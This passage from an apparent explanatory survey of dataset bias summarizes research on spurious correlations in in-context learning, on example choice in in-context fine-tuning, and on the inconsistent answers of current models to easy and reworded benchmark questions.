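With this reward, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the math problems, with or without a cue, and its accuracy did not fall. These results cover only math problems, so they do not show whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches on factual questions. Unlike balancing a dataset, this method does not require the developer to know which cue is misleading, but it does require a reliable judge.

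### Training a model to learn from examples

Developers can also train a model specifically to learn from the examples in its input. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) tested whether this produces a model that ignores misleading patterns. They mostly used images, where the pattern is easy to control. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds, and the background, water or land, usually matches the bird.

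Researchers trained small transformers on long sequences of labeled images followed by a new image to classify. In each sequence, 10% of the birds of each type appeared on the background usually paired with the other type. The test used all four combinations of bird and background equally often, and the main score was accuracy on the combination the model classified least accurately.

The standard method had two problems. First, the model hardly used the examples, scoring 87.0% with four of them and 84.8% with 512. Every training sequence had the same task, so the model could store what a waterbird looks like in its weights. Second, the model relied on the background, because the background was as helpful for the new image as for the examples.

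Harutyunyan and colleagues made one change for each problem. They shuffled the 768 numbers that represent each image to the transformer, using a different order for each sequence, so the model could not memorize which numbers indicate a waterbird and had to work it out from the examples. They also balanced the backgrounds of the images that the model had to classify during training, while leaving the examples biased, so the model made errors if it relied on the background.

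The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in percent, with 512 examples. The second column shows results after the researchers made the background much easier to detect. The third column is for CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the misleading feature is the person's sex.

| Training method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, clearer background | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.8 | 82.0 | 26.2 |
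| Shuffled numbers | 92.6 | 77.5 | 26.0 |
| Shuffled numbers and balanced questions | 92.0 | 90.2 | 68.5 |

Shuffling alone was enough on the original Waterbirds, probably because the image descriptions contained little about the background. When the misleading feature was stronger, the model needed both changes. The researchers found the same two weaknesses on MNLI, where the misleading feature was a negation word in the hypothesis. The balanced questions helped there too, but shuffling did less to make the model use its examples.

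The improved model had mostly learned to ignore one particular feature. After training on the original Waterbirds, it scored 100% on birds with the usual background and 0% on the others in a modified version where the background was easier to detect. Training on many artificial tasks with different misleading features helped only partly. A model trained this way scored 92.2% on the original Waterbirds with 256 examples, but about 2% on the modified version.

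The method also requires someone to label the misleading feature in the training data, so it has the same limitation as balancing a dataset. Language models usually acquire in-context learning from ordinary text, not from sequences like these, so the experiments show what can go wrong in such training rather than what has gone wrong in a particular language model.

#### Choosing the examples for in-context fine-tuning

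In a related method, in-context fine-tuning, developers put labeled examples before each training question and update the weights on the answer. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of these examples affects what the model learns. They fine-tuned four open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on translation from English, but also on semantic parsing and writing database queries.

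Models fine-tuned with randomly chosen examples learned to ignore them, because the examples rarely helped with the training question. When the researchers later put a closely related example in the prompt, these models gained little from it and did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples.

Choosing the most similar examples for every training question had a different drawback. The models used related examples, but in most tests they were less accurate when the prompt contained none. They also became somewhat more likely to copy an answer from the prompt, whether or not it was relevant. Copying works as a shortcut in this kind of training because every example resembles the question and its answer is usually close to the right one.

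To measure copying, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the question among the examples, then shuffled the answers so that every example had a wrong one. A model that matches the question to the most similar example should give the answer attached to the paraphrase, while a model that copies blindly might give any of the others. One of those is the correct answer to the question, so a model that ignores the examples and translates well would also appear to copy blindly. But the models trained on similar examples had the highest copying scores and generally relied least on their weights, so this flaw probably does not explain their scores.

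Mixing the two approaches worked best. Some training questions came with random examples, some with similar ones, and some with one similar example among random ones. The researchers also added paraphrases of the question to some prompts. The resulting models used related examples when the prompt had them and relied on their weights when it did not. As with dataset bias in ordinary fine-tuning, the training data has to include cases where the easy rule fails. Here the rule is about how to use a prompt, so a model can bring the bias to every prompt it receives.

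### Current models on easy questions

The best models now rarely fail on easy questions, but their answers are still inconsistent. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

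These results do not isolate dataset bias. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model can miscount mugs without using any shortcut. The researchers also selected for failure by starting each group from a question that at least one of five models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries. Some categories are more relevant to bias, such as those that require models to manipulate symbols by a rule while ignoring their meaning, or to follow instructions that go against their usual output. But to show that familiarity causes the errors, researchers would need to compare common and rare versions of the same task, as McCoy and colleagues did with ciphers.

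*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports similar inconsistency on text alone. It tested 21 models on reworded benchmark questions. On GSM8K, the median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved in their original form. Across models, this figure ranged from 8% to 82%. The median model also solved at least one rewording of 64% of the problems it had originally gotten wrong.

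If the models had mainly memorized the published questions, they should have done better on the original wording than on new wordings. The paper found no such general advantage. On every benchmark, some questions were easier in the original wording and others were harder. This suggests that the models were sensitive to wording in general more than biased toward the published versions, although it does not rule out shortcuts that work equally well in every wording.
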